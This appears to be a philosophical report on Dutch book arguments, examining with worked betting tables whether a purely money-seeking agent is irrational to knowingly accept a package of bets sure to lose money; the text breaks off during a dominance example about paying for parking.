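# Is It Irrational to Choose a Package of Bets That Is Sure to Lose Money?

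## Bets, packages and sure losses

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Many of its best-known arguments involve bets. A philosopher describes an agent whose beliefs fit together badly, finds a set of bets she would accept, and shows that together they would lose her money whatever happens. Philosophers have used such bets to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and that people who learn something new should revise their beliefs by one particular rule. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008) surveys many more arguments of this kind, some of them rather exotic.

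Arguments of this kind need a premise that links the loss to a fault in the agent. The usual premise is that it is irrational for her to accept the bets if she wants only more money, knows that they will lose and could decline them. This seems obvious, and authors often pass over it quickly. In the chapter *The subjective theory*, Donald Gillies takes it as obvious that a bettor will want to avoid a sure loss.

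### What a bet is worth

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Philosophers connect credences with choices using a simple bet called a unit bet, a ticket that pays $1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. The buyer's net payoff is what the ticket pays minus its price. It depends on the state, which is a way the world might turn out, specific enough to settle the bet. A ticket on rain bought for $0.50 has a net payoff of +$0.50 if it rains and −$0.50 if it does not.

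The expected value of a bet is the average of its payoffs across the states, each weighted by the agent's credence in that state. If her credence in rain is *x* and her credence in no rain is 1 − *x*, the ticket on rain has an expected value of *x* × $1 + (1 − *x*) × $0, or $*x*. Wolfgang Schwarz concludes in the course text *Probabilism* that $*x* is the most she should pay for it. If her credence in rain is 0.8, a ticket at $0.70 gives her an expected gain of $0.10, so she should buy it if money is all she cares about.

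She can also sell a ticket, which means taking the price now and owing $1 if the proposition is true. The standard arguments rely on the assumption that her highest buying price equals her lowest selling price. Real people offer less when buying and ask for more when selling. Gillies describes a procedure that removes this temptation. The bettor names a price first, and the opponent then decides who buys and how large the stake is. A share dealer who must price BP stock without knowing whether the customer means to buy or sell is in the same position, and has no reason to quote high or low.

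### Two tickets on the weather

A package is a set of bets considered together, with one net payoff in each possible state. Peterson's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a short introduction with the same title as Hájek's survey, gives an example with two tickets. One costs $0.50 and pays $1 if it rains today. The other costs $0.60 and pays $1 if it doesn't.

| State | Ticket on rain | Ticket on no rain | Net payoff of the package |
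|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.10 |
| No rain | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.10 |

The buyer pays $1.10 and gets back $1, because exactly one ticket will win. Either ticket alone might make money, but buying both is a sure loss, meaning that the net payoff is negative in every possible state. The loss occurs only if someone buys the tickets and the bets pay out. As Susan Vineberg stresses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, nobody loses money merely by being willing to buy them.

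Declining both tickets leaves the agent with $0 in either state, while buying both loses $0.10 in either state. One option dominates another if it gives a better result in every state, so declining dominates buying the pair. It does not dominate buying the rain ticket alone, since that ticket makes a profit if it rains. Richard Pettigrew, in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018), holds that a package like this is bad because refusing the bets dominates it.

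The table contains no credences. The buyer of both tickets loses ten cents whether the chance of rain is 10% or 90%, and she can work this out without checking the weather.

### The Dutch book theorem

Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would find both prices acceptable. Her credences add up to 1.1, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. The first of the three basic laws is that no credence is below 0. The second is that a tautology, a statement true by logic alone, gets a credence of 1. The third, finite additivity, is that if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey these laws, and philosophers call credences that break them incoherent.

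A Dutch book is a package of bets, each acceptable by the agent's own credences, that together produce a sure loss. Nobody has established where the name comes from. Hájek finds it in print by 1955, in a paper that credits it to bookmakers, and Peterson lists horse racing, Dutch auctions and a gangster nicknamed "Dutch" among the candidates. The Dutch book theorem is the following result:

*If an agent will buy or sell unit bets at prices equal to her credences, and those credences break any of the laws of probability, then there is a Dutch book against her.*

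The proof takes the laws one at a time. The interesting case is additivity, which *Probabilism* illustrates with a small example, given here in dollars. Let *A* and *B* be propositions that cannot both be true, such as that one horse wins a race and that another wins it. The agent's credence is 0.4 in *A*, 0.2 in *B*, and 0.5 in "*A* or *B*", where additivity requires 0.6. She will therefore buy a ticket on *A* for $0.40, buy a ticket on *B* for $0.20, and sell a ticket on "*A* or *B*" for $0.50.

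| State | *A*, bought at $0.40 | *B*, bought at $0.20 | "*A* or *B*", sold at $0.50 | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* is true | +$0.60 | −$0.20 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| *B* is true | −$0.40 | +$0.80 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Neither is true | −$0.40 | −$0.20 | +$0.50 | −$0.10 |

Together, the tickets on *A* and *B* pay the same as a ticket on "*A* or *B*", which is $1 if either horse wins. In effect, she has bought that ticket for $0.60 and sold it for $0.50. More generally, if her credences in *A*, *B* and "*A* or *B*" are *p*, *q* and *r*, and *r* is less than *p* + *q*, she loses *p* + *q* − *r* dollars in all three states.

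If *r* is greater than *p* + *q*, the opponent makes the same trades in the opposite direction. Skyrms gives an example of this sort in *Coherence*, in which the bookmaker has the bad prices. The bookmaker values a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins at one ounce, the same contract on Molly at one ounce, and a contract on "Stewball or Molly" at four ounces. A customer buys the two single contracts for two ounces, sells the bookmaker the combined one for four, and has gained two ounces before the race begins. If either horse wins, the payment from that horse's contract covers what the customer owes on the combined one.

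The weather tickets have the same structure, although the agent in that case only buys tickets. Selling a ticket on a proposition for $*x* has the same net effect, in every state, as buying a ticket on its negation for $(1 − *x*). So instead of selling "*A* or *B*" for $0.50, the agent in the horse race could buy a ticket on "neither *A* nor *B*" for $0.50. She would then have paid $1.10 for three tickets, exactly one of which must win.

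Pettigrew states the general case in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*. Suppose the agent has credences *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ in *n* propositions and takes a package of bets on them with stakes *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ, where a negative stake means she sells the bet. She pays *S*₁*c*₁ + … + *S*ₙ*c*ₙ for the package. In each state it returns *S*₁*w*₁ + … + *S*ₙ*w*ₙ, where *w*ᵢ is 1 if the *i*th proposition is true and 0 otherwise. The package is a Dutch book when the return is less than the price in every state. In the horse race the stakes are 1, 1 and −1, the price is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = $0.10, and the return is $0 in all three states.

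Showing that incoherent agents are exposed to a sure loss would mean little if coherent agents were just as exposed. Hájek points out that anyone who breaks the laws of probability will eventually die, but so will everyone who obeys them, so death gives nobody a reason to obey. The converse Dutch book theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, shows that if an agent's betting prices obey the laws of probability, no Dutch book at those prices exists. Each bet she accepts has an expected net payoff of zero or more by her credences. When credences are coherent, the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the package also has an expected net payoff of zero or more. If it lost money in every state, its expected net payoff would be negative, so at least one state must leave her without a loss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points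 out, Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many bets, which is an important restriction.

### Ramsey and de Finetti

Two people arrived at these ideas separately within a couple of years. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926. It came out in 1931, after his death at the age of 26. Ramsey proposed to measure belief by its effect on action, and considered the old method of offering someone a bet fundamentally sound. He mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, remarking that a person who broke the laws of probability could have "a book made against him by a cunning better". Ramsey's main complaint about such a person seems to have been that his choices would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered. Philosophers still argue over how much weight Ramsey gave to the loss of money.

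Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, had written a full account of the subject by April 1928 and began to publish it in 1930, before Ramsey's paper was published. According to Gillies, Ramsey never heard of de Finetti, and de Finetti probably did not read Ramsey until after 1937. De Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting rates and introduced the word "coherent" for rates that avoid a Dutch book. According to *Probabilism*, he also published the first proof of the theorem.

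Ramsey and de Finetti differed over what the bets should pay. Ramsey wanted payment in whatever the agent ultimately values, because large sums of money distort people's choices and small sums give them too little reason to bother. De Finetti, at least early on, accepted modest sums of money, and he used to have students quote betting rates on Italian football matches.

### The three steps of the argument

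With the theorem and its converse in hand, a philosopher who wants to defend probabilism still has work to do. In *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* Pettigrew breaks the argument into three steps, which for the laws of probability come to this:

1. An agent's credences fix the prices she should accept, both for single bets and, given the package principle (the assumption that bets are worth together the sum of what each is worth alone), for several at once.
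2. By the Dutch book theorem, incoherent credences lead her to accept a package with a sure loss. By the converse theorem, coherent ones do not.
3. It is irrational to accept such a loss when she could avoid it.

The theorems are mathematically proven, but the link between credences and prices is open to dispute. For example, someone who needs the bus fare home may sensibly gamble at terrible odds. Schwarz observes in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* that an agent who is nearly certain she will buy no bets today shouldn't pay $0.90 for a ticket on that proposition, because buying the ticket makes it false.

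Brian Hedden has a more technical objection, which Pettigrew sets out in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*. Hedden holds that even an incoherent agent should judge a bet by its expected value, which for such agents can conflict with the rule "pay up to your credence". By the weather bettor's own credences, for example, the rain ticket at $0.50 has an expected net payoff of 0.5 × $0.50 − 0.6 × $0.50, or −$0.05, and the other ticket has one of −$0.06. If she follows Hedden's rule, she declines both, so there is no Dutch book.

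Pettigrew replies that the agent may still choose badly. Suppose there are three possible states, and her incoherent credences are 0.7 in the first state and 0 in "the second or the third", but 0.8 in "the first or the second" and 0 in the third. One option is worth 78 to her in the first state and 77 in the other two. A rival option is worth 74 in the first two states and 75 in the third. The rival is worse in every state, but its expected value is 0.8 × 74 = 59.2, compared with 0.7 × 78 = 54.6 for the better option, so under Hedden's rule she should choose the rival. This example involves no book of bets, but Pettigrew still needs a principle that choosing a dominated option is irrational, which is closely related to step 3.

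For bets, Schwarz restricts that step to an agent whose only final aim is to have more money (a pure wealth-maximiser). A loss is avoidable if some available alternative is certain to leave her with more. The sure-loss premise is that a pure wealth-maximiser is irrational if she knowingly accepts an avoidable sure loss.

The rest of this report examines this premise, which can be assessed without settling the others. Even if credences have no fixed connection with prices, or people do not have numerical credences at all, a pure wealth-maximiser who pays $1.10 for the two weather tickets, knowing what they return, is $0.10 poorer than she had to be, and one can still ask whether that makes her irrational. Accepting the premise does not commit anyone to probabilism either, because inferring a fault in the buyer's beliefs from a bad purchase requires a further argument.

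## What the premise says: known, avoidable, guaranteed and net

In full, the sure-loss premise is this:

*Suppose an agent's only final aim is to have more money. She accepts a package of bets, knowing that its net payoff is negative in every possible state, and knowing that some other option open to her would leave her with more money in every one of those states. Then she is irrational.*

Let *X*(*s*) be the net payoff of the package in state *s*, and let *Y*(*s*) be the net payoff of the other option. The premise applies when the agent knows that *X*(*s*) < 0 and *Y*(*s*) > *X*(*s*) for every *s*. The comparison is state by state. Suppose the package loses $10 in rain and $50 in dry weather, while the alternative loses $5 in rain and $45 in dry weather. The alternative leaves her $5 better off in either case, even though its $45 loss in dry weather is bigger than the package's $10 loss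 in rain.

Schwarz states the guiding idea similarly, calling it irrational for such an agent to enter losing deals "knowingly and avoidably". These adverbs matter because sensible people accept sure losses fairly often.

### Losses the agent cannot see

A mathematical claim is true in every possible state or in none, whether or not anybody has proved it. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays $1 if *M* is true, where *M* is a claim that mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. An agent who is 50% confident in *M* buys the ticket for $0.40. If *M* is false, she has accepted a sure loss of $0.40 that she could have avoided by keeping her money. But nobody could have told her so, and the ticket was good value on her evidence. She isn't irrational, and the premise doesn't imply that she is, because she didn't know that the loss was sure.

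Kennedy and Chihara's *The Dutch book argument* (1979) uses a harder case of this kind. The agent has to quote prices for both *M* and its negation, and an opponent then decides who buys and who sells. As Vineberg explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any price strictly between $0 and $1 leaves the agent open to a sure loss, yet an intermediate credence may best reflect her evidence, so it would be odd to call her more rational for jumping to certainty.

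*In Defence of the Dutch Book Argument* (1985) replies that the opponent can be sure of winning only by knowing something that the agent does not. For example, suppose the agent quotes $0.50 for each ticket, and the opponent makes her buy *a* tickets on *M* and *b* tickets on its negation (negative numbers mean that she sells). She pays (*a* + *b*)/2 dollars and gets back *a* dollars if *M* is true and *b* dollars if it is false. Her net payoff is (*a* − *b*)/2 in the first case and (*b* − *a*)/2 in the second. These are negatives of each other, so an opponent who doesn't know whether *M* is true cannot pick a package that is certain to beat her.

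Her position changes if she knows that the opponent has seen a proof or a refutation of *M*. Suppose her credence in *M* is 0.7 and she must quote a price for a single $1 ticket on it. If she quotes $0.70, she knows she will lose, because the opponent will buy from her if *M* is true, which costs her $0.30, and sell to her if it is false, which costs her $0.70. If she quotes $1, she loses nothing if *M* is true and $1 if it is false. By her own credence, her expected loss is $0.42 at the first price and $0.30 at the second, so she should quote $1 even though she is only 70% sure of *M*. Quoting $0.70 would be a mistake, but the premise doesn't cover it, because although the loss is known and sure, no other price is certain to leave her with more.

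What an agent knows can also change while the bets stay the same. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the example of a first-year logic student who has to find out whether a formula called Peirce's law is a tautology. It is, but she is surely not irrational to be less than certain of that when she starts the truth table. If she sells a $1 ticket on the formula for $0.50 then, she will lose $0.50 in every state that logic allows, but she has not been foolish. Once she has completed the table's four rows and found the formula true in each, it would be foolish to sell the same ticket at the same price.

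Ignorance is less forgivable in a buyer of the two weather tickets who never adds $0.50 to $0.60. She doesn't know that she is going to lose, so the premise does not apply to her, but she could have found out in a few seconds. One can criticise her for not checking, but that is different from saying that she chose badly given what she knew. Pettigrew uses a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, about the expected benefit of gathering information before a decision, to work out when logical ignorance is itself a fault. He argues that it is always a fault for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and memory.

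### Which states count

"Every possible state" is vague unless we specify which states are possible. The second law of probability, in its usual form, requires certainty only about tautologies. An agent can obey it and still sell, for $0.90, a $1 ticket on "if Fido barks, then something barks", which is a truth of logic but not a tautology in the narrow sense. She is then sure to lose $0.10. Extending the law to all truths of logic would still not cover Vineberg's next example, "nothing is both red and green all over", which is a necessary truth but not a truth of logic. Even if the law covered all necessary truths, an agent could bet against a contingent fact that she knows.

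Betting against some necessary truths is not foolish. Hájek mentions the claims that water is H₂O and that Hesperus is Phosphorus (the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus). Many philosophers hold that such claims could not have been false, yet scientists and astronomers had to discover them. Somebody who sold a ticket on "Hesperus is Phosphorus" before the discovery may have been perfectly rational, even though she was bound to lose, in the sense that she would lose in every possible state.

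Pettigrew asks which worlds should count when we say it is irrational to choose an option that does worse than another in all of them. If only the actual world counted, it would be irrational to take any bet that turns out to lose. Counting all metaphysically possible worlds gives the wrong result about Hesperus, and counting all logically possible worlds gives the wrong result about the logic student. Following Ian Hacking, Pettigrew settles on the worlds that are "personally possible" for the agent, meaning those she has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. If an option does worse than another in all of these, she can already tell that she should not take it.

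This seems the right reading of the sure-loss premise, since it also handles known facts correctly. Suppose the agent has learned that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup, and knows that only one team can win. An England victory is logically possible, but she has ruled it out. If she pays $0.05 for a ticket on England, she loses five cents in every state she has not ruled out. For someone who wants only money, that is no more sensible than buying both weather tickets.

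The choice of states also affects the Dutch book theorem. In the horse race described earlier, the agent bought tickets on *A* and *B* for $0.40 and $0.20, and sold one on "*A* or *B*" for $0.50. Suppose the third ticket is in a language she can't read, so she doesn't know how it relates to the other two. As far as she can tell, *A* might be true while *B* and the claim on the third ticket are false, in which case she would make $0.60 − $0.20 + $0.50 = $0.90. If she still thinks, after someone translates the ticket, that *A* and *B* might both be true (as in a dead heat), then in that state she would again make $0.90, from $0.60 + $0.80 − $0.50. She loses $0.10 in every remaining state only once she learns that there can be just one winner. Pettigrew relies here on a theorem of de Finetti's, which implies that ruling out more states can only add to the sets of credences that expose an agent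 to a sure loss in this sense.

Philosophers who use Dutch books to defend the laws of probability have a reason to read "sure" more narrowly. If a loss counts as sure whenever it follows from facts the agent knows, an agent whose credences obey all three laws can still be open to a sure loss, because she might be only 95% confident of something she knows. The converse theorem then fails. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a strict standard modelled on logical inconsistency, by which a set of bets counts against the agent only if it would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. A bet that some ball is both red and green all over would presumably not count against her, since "red" and "green" could be reinterpreted as "round" and "heavy". Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, objects that Mahtani's account fails to support some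 highly plausible requirements of coherence. Whoever is right, a standard for incoherent beliefs need not be the standard for foolish purchases. An agent who knows that no ball is red and green all over still wastes her money if she buys that bet. But an argument that uses both the theorem and the premise has to use "sure" in the same sense throughout.

The loss must also occur in every state, which excludes two cases. In the first, the opponent has inside information. Hájek points out that a bookmaker who knows the result of a race can take the agent's money, but only because of how the race turned out. The same bets would have paid her if another horse had won. The second is what Hájek calls a semi-Dutch book, a package that loses in at least one state and at best breaks even in the others. For example, an agent who is certain of rain might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.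 She gains nothing if it rains and loses $1 if it doesn't, but she can defend the purchase by saying she is certain it will rain. She couldn't defend a package that loses in every state this way, because she would lose money whether or not it rained.

### Certain given the choice

A loss can be guaranteed in two senses. In the first, the payoff table shows a loss in every state. In the second, the agent is certain of losing once she supposes that she makes the choice, though the table shows a gain in some states.

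The two senses agree for ordinary bets, because the agent doesn't think her choice has anything to do with the outcome. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) calls such bets simple. A bet on tomorrow's weather is simple, and so is a spectator's bet on the World Series, but a player's bet on the World Series may not be, since the player may take the decision to bet as a sign of who will win. The two senses can differ when a bet isn't simple. For example, the ticket on "I will buy no bets today" makes a profit in a state that the buyer cannot be in. The sure-loss premise, as stated here, covers only losses in every state.

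### The cancelled bet

Last week a bettor agreed to pay $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. She cannot withdraw for free. Before the toss, the other party offers to release her for $10.

| State | Keep the bet | Pay $10 to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$100 | −$10 |
| Tails | $0 | −$10 |

If she pays, the bet and the cancellation together lose her $10 in both states. She knows this and cares only about money, but paying is still reasonable because keeping the bet has an expected payoff of −$50. The loss is not avoidable in the premise's sense, because her only alternative might cost her ten times as much. Hájek gives a more extreme example, in which losing a penny for sure is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

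The premise requires a single alternative that does better in every state. Suppose the other party also offers to switch her bet for free, so that she would owe $100 on tails and nothing on heads. Switching turns out better than paying $10 to cancel if the coin lands heads, and keeping the original bet turns out better if it lands tails. She can therefore be certain that one of the free options will turn out better than cancelling. But she doesn't know which one, and each has an expected payoff of −$50, so paying $10 is still the sensible choice.

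A sure loss can be avoidable even if every option open to her loses money. If a second person offers to take the bet from her for $20, and she accepts while the $10 offer is still open, she has accepted an avoidable sure loss, because she pays $10 more than she had to.

Whether a loss is avoidable also depends on when we count her options. Suppose that last week, when she took on the obligation for nothing, she was already planning to cancel it for $10. She could have done neither then, which would have left her $10 richer in both states. Her plan was therefore an avoidable sure loss, even though paying was the right thing to do once she had the obligation. Patrick Maher, whose view Hájek reports, distinguishes accepting a sure loss from choosing a dominated act, and argues that only the latter is irrational. That seems clearly correct in the cancelled-bet case.

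### What goes into the net payoff

Skyrms (1993) defines a Dutch book by the net payoff of the whole set of wagers, and the premise likewise concerns the total. That total must also include any other change in the agent's wealth that results from the choice. If the bookmaker gives $0.25 back to every customer who buys two tickets, the buyer of the weather tickets loses $0.10 on the bets but gains $0.15 overall. Vineberg mentions a possible prize for having incoherent credences. If the prize is in cash and large enough, the agent has no net loss and the premise doesn't apply.

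Whether a package loses money can depend on when the payments are made. Suppose an agent sells two tickets today for $0.90 altogether, one on rain in London on this date next year and one on no rain. A year from now she will owe exactly $1. If we ignore the delay, this is a sure loss of $0.10, but it is also a loan of $0.90 at about 11% interest. If she can earn 15% on the money, she will have $1.035 when the debt falls due, so the deal makes her richer. Vineberg cites Darrell Rowbottom for the general point that selling a bet, which brings in money now, can be worth more than buying one at the same price. To compare options fairly, one has to count what the agent will have on the same date under each.

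The agent must also care about the total. The agent in Schwarz's argument considers only the deal in front of her and ignores her other bets. Schwarz admits to being not entirely happy with the step from her losses to her irrationality, since she doesn't care about her net wealth. The step would be much more compelling if she did care, but then one would have to explain why she accepted the individual deals. The pure wealth-maximiser in the sure-loss premise does care about the total, and the premise leaves open how she came to accept the package.

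### What the agent wants

Most people who accept sure losses want something besides money. A couple at the races might back every horse, knowing that the bookmaker's margin will cost them a few dollars, because they enjoy having a winner to cheer. An aunt might accept hopeless odds from her nephew to give him $20 that he would be too proud to take as a present. Someone might lose money publicly to protest against a betting company's terms. Vineberg accepts that a sure loss on a bet can be rational when something of value other than the stake depends on it. These people are not counterexamples to the premise, because they are not pure wealth-maximisers.

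The restriction to agents who want only money is therefore strong, though it is often accompanied by a stronger one. David Christensen's version of the Dutch book argument, which Vineberg and Hájek discuss, concerns "simple agents", who value only money and value it linearly, meaning that they care equally about each extra dollar however many they already have. The sure-loss premise assumes only that more money is better.

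To see why, let *u*(*w*) be the value that an agent places on having *w* dollars, and suppose only that *u* goes up whenever *w* does. Suppose she starts with *W* dollars, and in every state *s* the alternative's payoff *Y*(*s*) is greater than the package's payoff *X*(*s*). Then *u*(*W* + *Y*(*s*)) is greater than *u*(*W* + *X*(*s*)) for every *s*. Expected value is the average of these values weighted by her probabilities, so the alternative has the higher expected value whatever probabilities she gives to the states and whatever the shape of *u*.

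Prices depend more on the shape of *u*. The rule that an agent should pay up to $*x* for a $1 ticket when her credence is *x* assumes that she values money linearly. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* treats linearity and risk neutrality, which Pettigrew concedes are unrealistic, as assumptions of the pricing rule, and uses a separate thesis about dominated choices as the sure-loss premise.

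Kelly bettors, named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, by contrast choose bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. For them, going from $100 to $200 is worth as much as going from $200 to $400. Suppose such a bettor has $200 and is considering a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If she buys it at price *c*, she will have $(300 − *c*) on heads and $(200 − *c*) on tails. She is indifferent when the average of the logarithms of these amounts equals the logarithm of 200, which is when (300 − *c*)(200 − *c*) = 200². The most she would pay is therefore about $43.84. A similar calculation gives the lowest price she would accept for the ticket if she already owned it.

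| | Linear value | Logarithmic value, starting with $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price for the heads ticket | $50.00 | $43.84 |
| Lowest price at which she would sell it | $50.00 | $56.16 |
| Highest price for the heads and tails tickets together | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Highest price to cancel the $100 obligation | $50.00 | $58.58 |

The Kelly bettor breaks two assumptions of the standard Dutch book argument. Her buying price differs from her selling price, and the package principle fails because each ticket alone is worth $43.84 to her, while the pair is worth $100. There is still nothing wrong with her credence in heads, which is exactly 0.5. With a $1 ticket the effect almost disappears, because she would pay more than 49.9 cents for it. This is one reason de Finetti could work with modest sums.

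Both bettors would refuse to pay $110 for the pair of coin tickets. They disagree about what one ticket is worth and about how much to pay to get rid of a risk, but the pair is certain to pay $100, so buying it for $110 would leave either of them $10 poorer however the coin lands.

### Does the loss matter?

In the cancelled-bet case the agent accepts a sure loss but isn't irrational. An agent can also seem irrational without losing anything. Elga describes two bets on a proposition *H*, such as "It will rain tomorrow". Bet A wins $15 if *H* is false and loses $10 if it is true, while Bet B wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false.

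| State | Bet A only | Bet B only | Both bets | Neither bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* is true | −$10 | +$15 | +$5 | $0 |
| *H* is false | +$15 | −$10 | +$5 | $0 |

Someone who takes both bets is certain to lose one of them but to gain $5 overall. Someone who refuses both keeps the money she had, so she has not made a loss by any ordinary standard. But she has given up a sure $5, and Elga holds that a perfectly rational agent who cares only about money would not refuse both.

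Elga does not claim that she must take both. If her credence in *H* is *p*, Bet A's expected payoff is 15 − 25*p* dollars and Bet B's is 25*p* − 10. Bet A is worth taking when *p* is below 0.6 and Bet B when *p* is above 0.4, so at least one is worth taking whatever *p* is. An agent who is nearly sure of rain does best to take Bet B alone.

Elga uses the example against the view that credences can rationally be imprecise, so that a person's confidence in *H* might span 10% to 80% instead of having one value. He offers the bets one after the other and tells the agent in advance that both are coming. If she has such a credence, it seems that she may refuse Bet A, which is bad at 80%, and then Bet B, which is bad at 10%. Elga finds this absurd but admits he has no further argument and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly. Isaac Levi had considered a similar case and accepted the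 result. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has not established the principle he relies on.

This dispute is about choices made in sequence, and there is much less to disagree about if the agent picks one of the four columns in a single choice. Levi's rule permits an option only if it has the highest expected payoff on at least one of the probabilities in her range. Refusing both bets fails this test because taking both is worth $5 more on every probability in the range. Even a defender of imprecise credences can therefore agree that refusing both is a mistake here, although the agent loses no money by it.

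So the fault seems to lie in choosing a dominated option, and the loss is incidental. Pacuit's *Rationality (Lecture 6)* states the principle behind the Dutch book argument without mentioning losses. On this version, a practically rational agent never freely does something when another act is certain to leave her better off in all possible circumstances. The sure-loss premise is a special case of that principle, restricted to money and to options that leave the agent with less than she started with.

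The starting point for measuring the agent's losses is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Suppose the bookmaker gives her $5 at noon and then subtracts $5 from every figure in Elga's table. Measured from her wealth just after that payment, refusing both bets is a sure loss of $5, and taking both breaks even. Yet whatever she chooses, she ends the day with the same wealth in every state as in the original version. A pure wealth-maximiser has no reason to care which version she is in, so it would be strange if refusing both bets were irrational in this one and acceptable in the original.

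## The case for the premise when the whole package is chosen at once

In the simplest test of the premise, a pure wealth-maximiser either buys both weather tickets for $1.10 or declines and pays nothing. She can't buy just one ticket, and nobody will make her a further offer. Peterson compares a purchase like this to pressing a button that destroys a dollar in your wallet, and holds that knowingly taking bets that together must lose money is just as irrational.

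The buyer of the tickets is certain to hold a winning one, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants only money. To her, a button that takes $1.10 from her wallet and puts back $1 is no better than one that takes ten cents.

### The agent's own aim

The most direct argument for the premise appeals only to what the agent wants and knows. She wants more money, and she knows that whether or not it rains, she will have ten cents more if she declines. She therefore knows that declining serves her aim better, even though she doesn't know whether it will rain. Pettigrew explains in the blog post *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* (2018) that accepting is a mistake because an agent who acts is trying to do as well as she can, and here she can know in advance that something else would do better.

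Someone who buys only the rain ticket and loses because it stays dry has had ordinary bad luck, and can say that rain had seemed likely. The buyer of both tickets can't offer that defense, because she would have wanted to decline the package whether she had learned beforehand that it would rain or that it would stay dry.

This argument avoids a common complaint about consistency requirements because it starts from the agent's aim. The psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), object to calling people irrational for breaking a formal rule without asking what they are trying to achieve. They adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which Mr Polite declines the last apple in a fruit basket but would have taken one if there had been two. He breaks the rule that adding an option should not reverse someone's preference between the others, but he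 does so only to be polite. No similar explanation can excuse the buyer of the weather tickets, because the purchase works against her only aim.

### Dominance and expected utility

A shorter argument appeals to dominance. Declining leaves the agent better off than buying the pair whatever happens, and it is irrational to choose an option that is dominated in this way. In the lecture slides *The Dutch Book Theorem*, Gray uses the same reasoning to show that two bets on a World Cup match cannot be fair together, although each looks fair by the agent's credences. Pacuit lists the dominance principle separately from the thesis that rational agents maximise expected utility, and one can accept the principle while rejecting the thesis.

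Expected utility is expected value with the agent's utility function *u* in place of dollars. Someone who does accept the thesis reaches the same verdict, because an option that does better in every state has the higher expected utility for any *u* that rises with money. When declining costs nothing, there is also a proof that doesn't compare the options state by state. Let *m* be the smallest amount that the package can lose. If the agent starts with *W* dollars, every possible result of accepting has utility at most *u*(*W* − *m*). An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the expected utility of accepting is also at most *u*(*W* − *m*), which is less than *u*(*W*), the expected utility of declining.

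The proof works for any credences that obey the laws of probability. With finitely many states there is always a smallest possible loss, but packages of infinitely many bets need separate treatment.

The proof doesn't need all the laws of probability. If an agent gives no state a negative weight and at least one state a positive weight, any package that loses in every state will have a negative expected payoff, even if her weights don't add up to 1. With a negative weight, the expected payoff can be positive. Suppose a package loses $10 if it rains and $1 if it doesn't, and an agent has the absurd credences of −1 in rain and 2 in no rain. These add up to 1, but by her calculation the package has an expected payoff of (−1) × (−$10) + 2 × (−$1), or +$8. Schwarz sets a similar question about which laws are needed as an exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

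This applies even to the weather bettor from earlier, whose credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.6 in no rain made each ticket look acceptable at its price. If she evaluates the pair as a single option, she gets 0.5 × (−$0.10) + 0.6 × (−$0.10), or −$0.11, so she should turn it down when the tickets are offered together. Her incoherent credences lead her to accept a sure loss only if she prices the tickets separately.

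### Risk aversion

People who dislike risk often refuse bets that would make money on average. The Kelly bettor with $200, for example, would not pay $45 for the $100 ticket on heads, although the expected profit is $5.

Risk aversion cannot justify choosing a package that is sure to lose money, because the proof holds for every utility function that rises with money. Replacing expected utility with a more cautious or more reckless rule doesn't justify it either. An agent who judged each option only by its worst possible result would decline the package, and so would one who looked only at the best.

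Risk-averse people sometimes pay to avoid danger, which can look like accepting a sure loss. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone with £10,000 has a 5% chance of losing £9,000 and can insure against it for £1,000. If her utility is logarithmic, she should buy the policy, because it leaves her with £9,000 whatever happens, while going uninsured is worth only as much to her as having about £8,913 for certain.

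Although she is certain to end up £1,000 below her present wealth, the policy itself does not lose money in every state. If disaster strikes, it pays £9,000 for a fee of £1,000, a gain of £8,000 when she needs it. A package that loses in every state is no use as insurance, because it would take even more money from her in the disaster.

### When the choice affects the state

Dominance reasoning can go wrong if the agent's choice influences which state she will be in. Suppose a driver can pay $10 to park in a street where people who don't pay nearly always get a $50 fine.

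| State | Pay for parking | Don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| She gets a fine | −$60 | −$50 |
| She gets no fine | −$10 | $0 |

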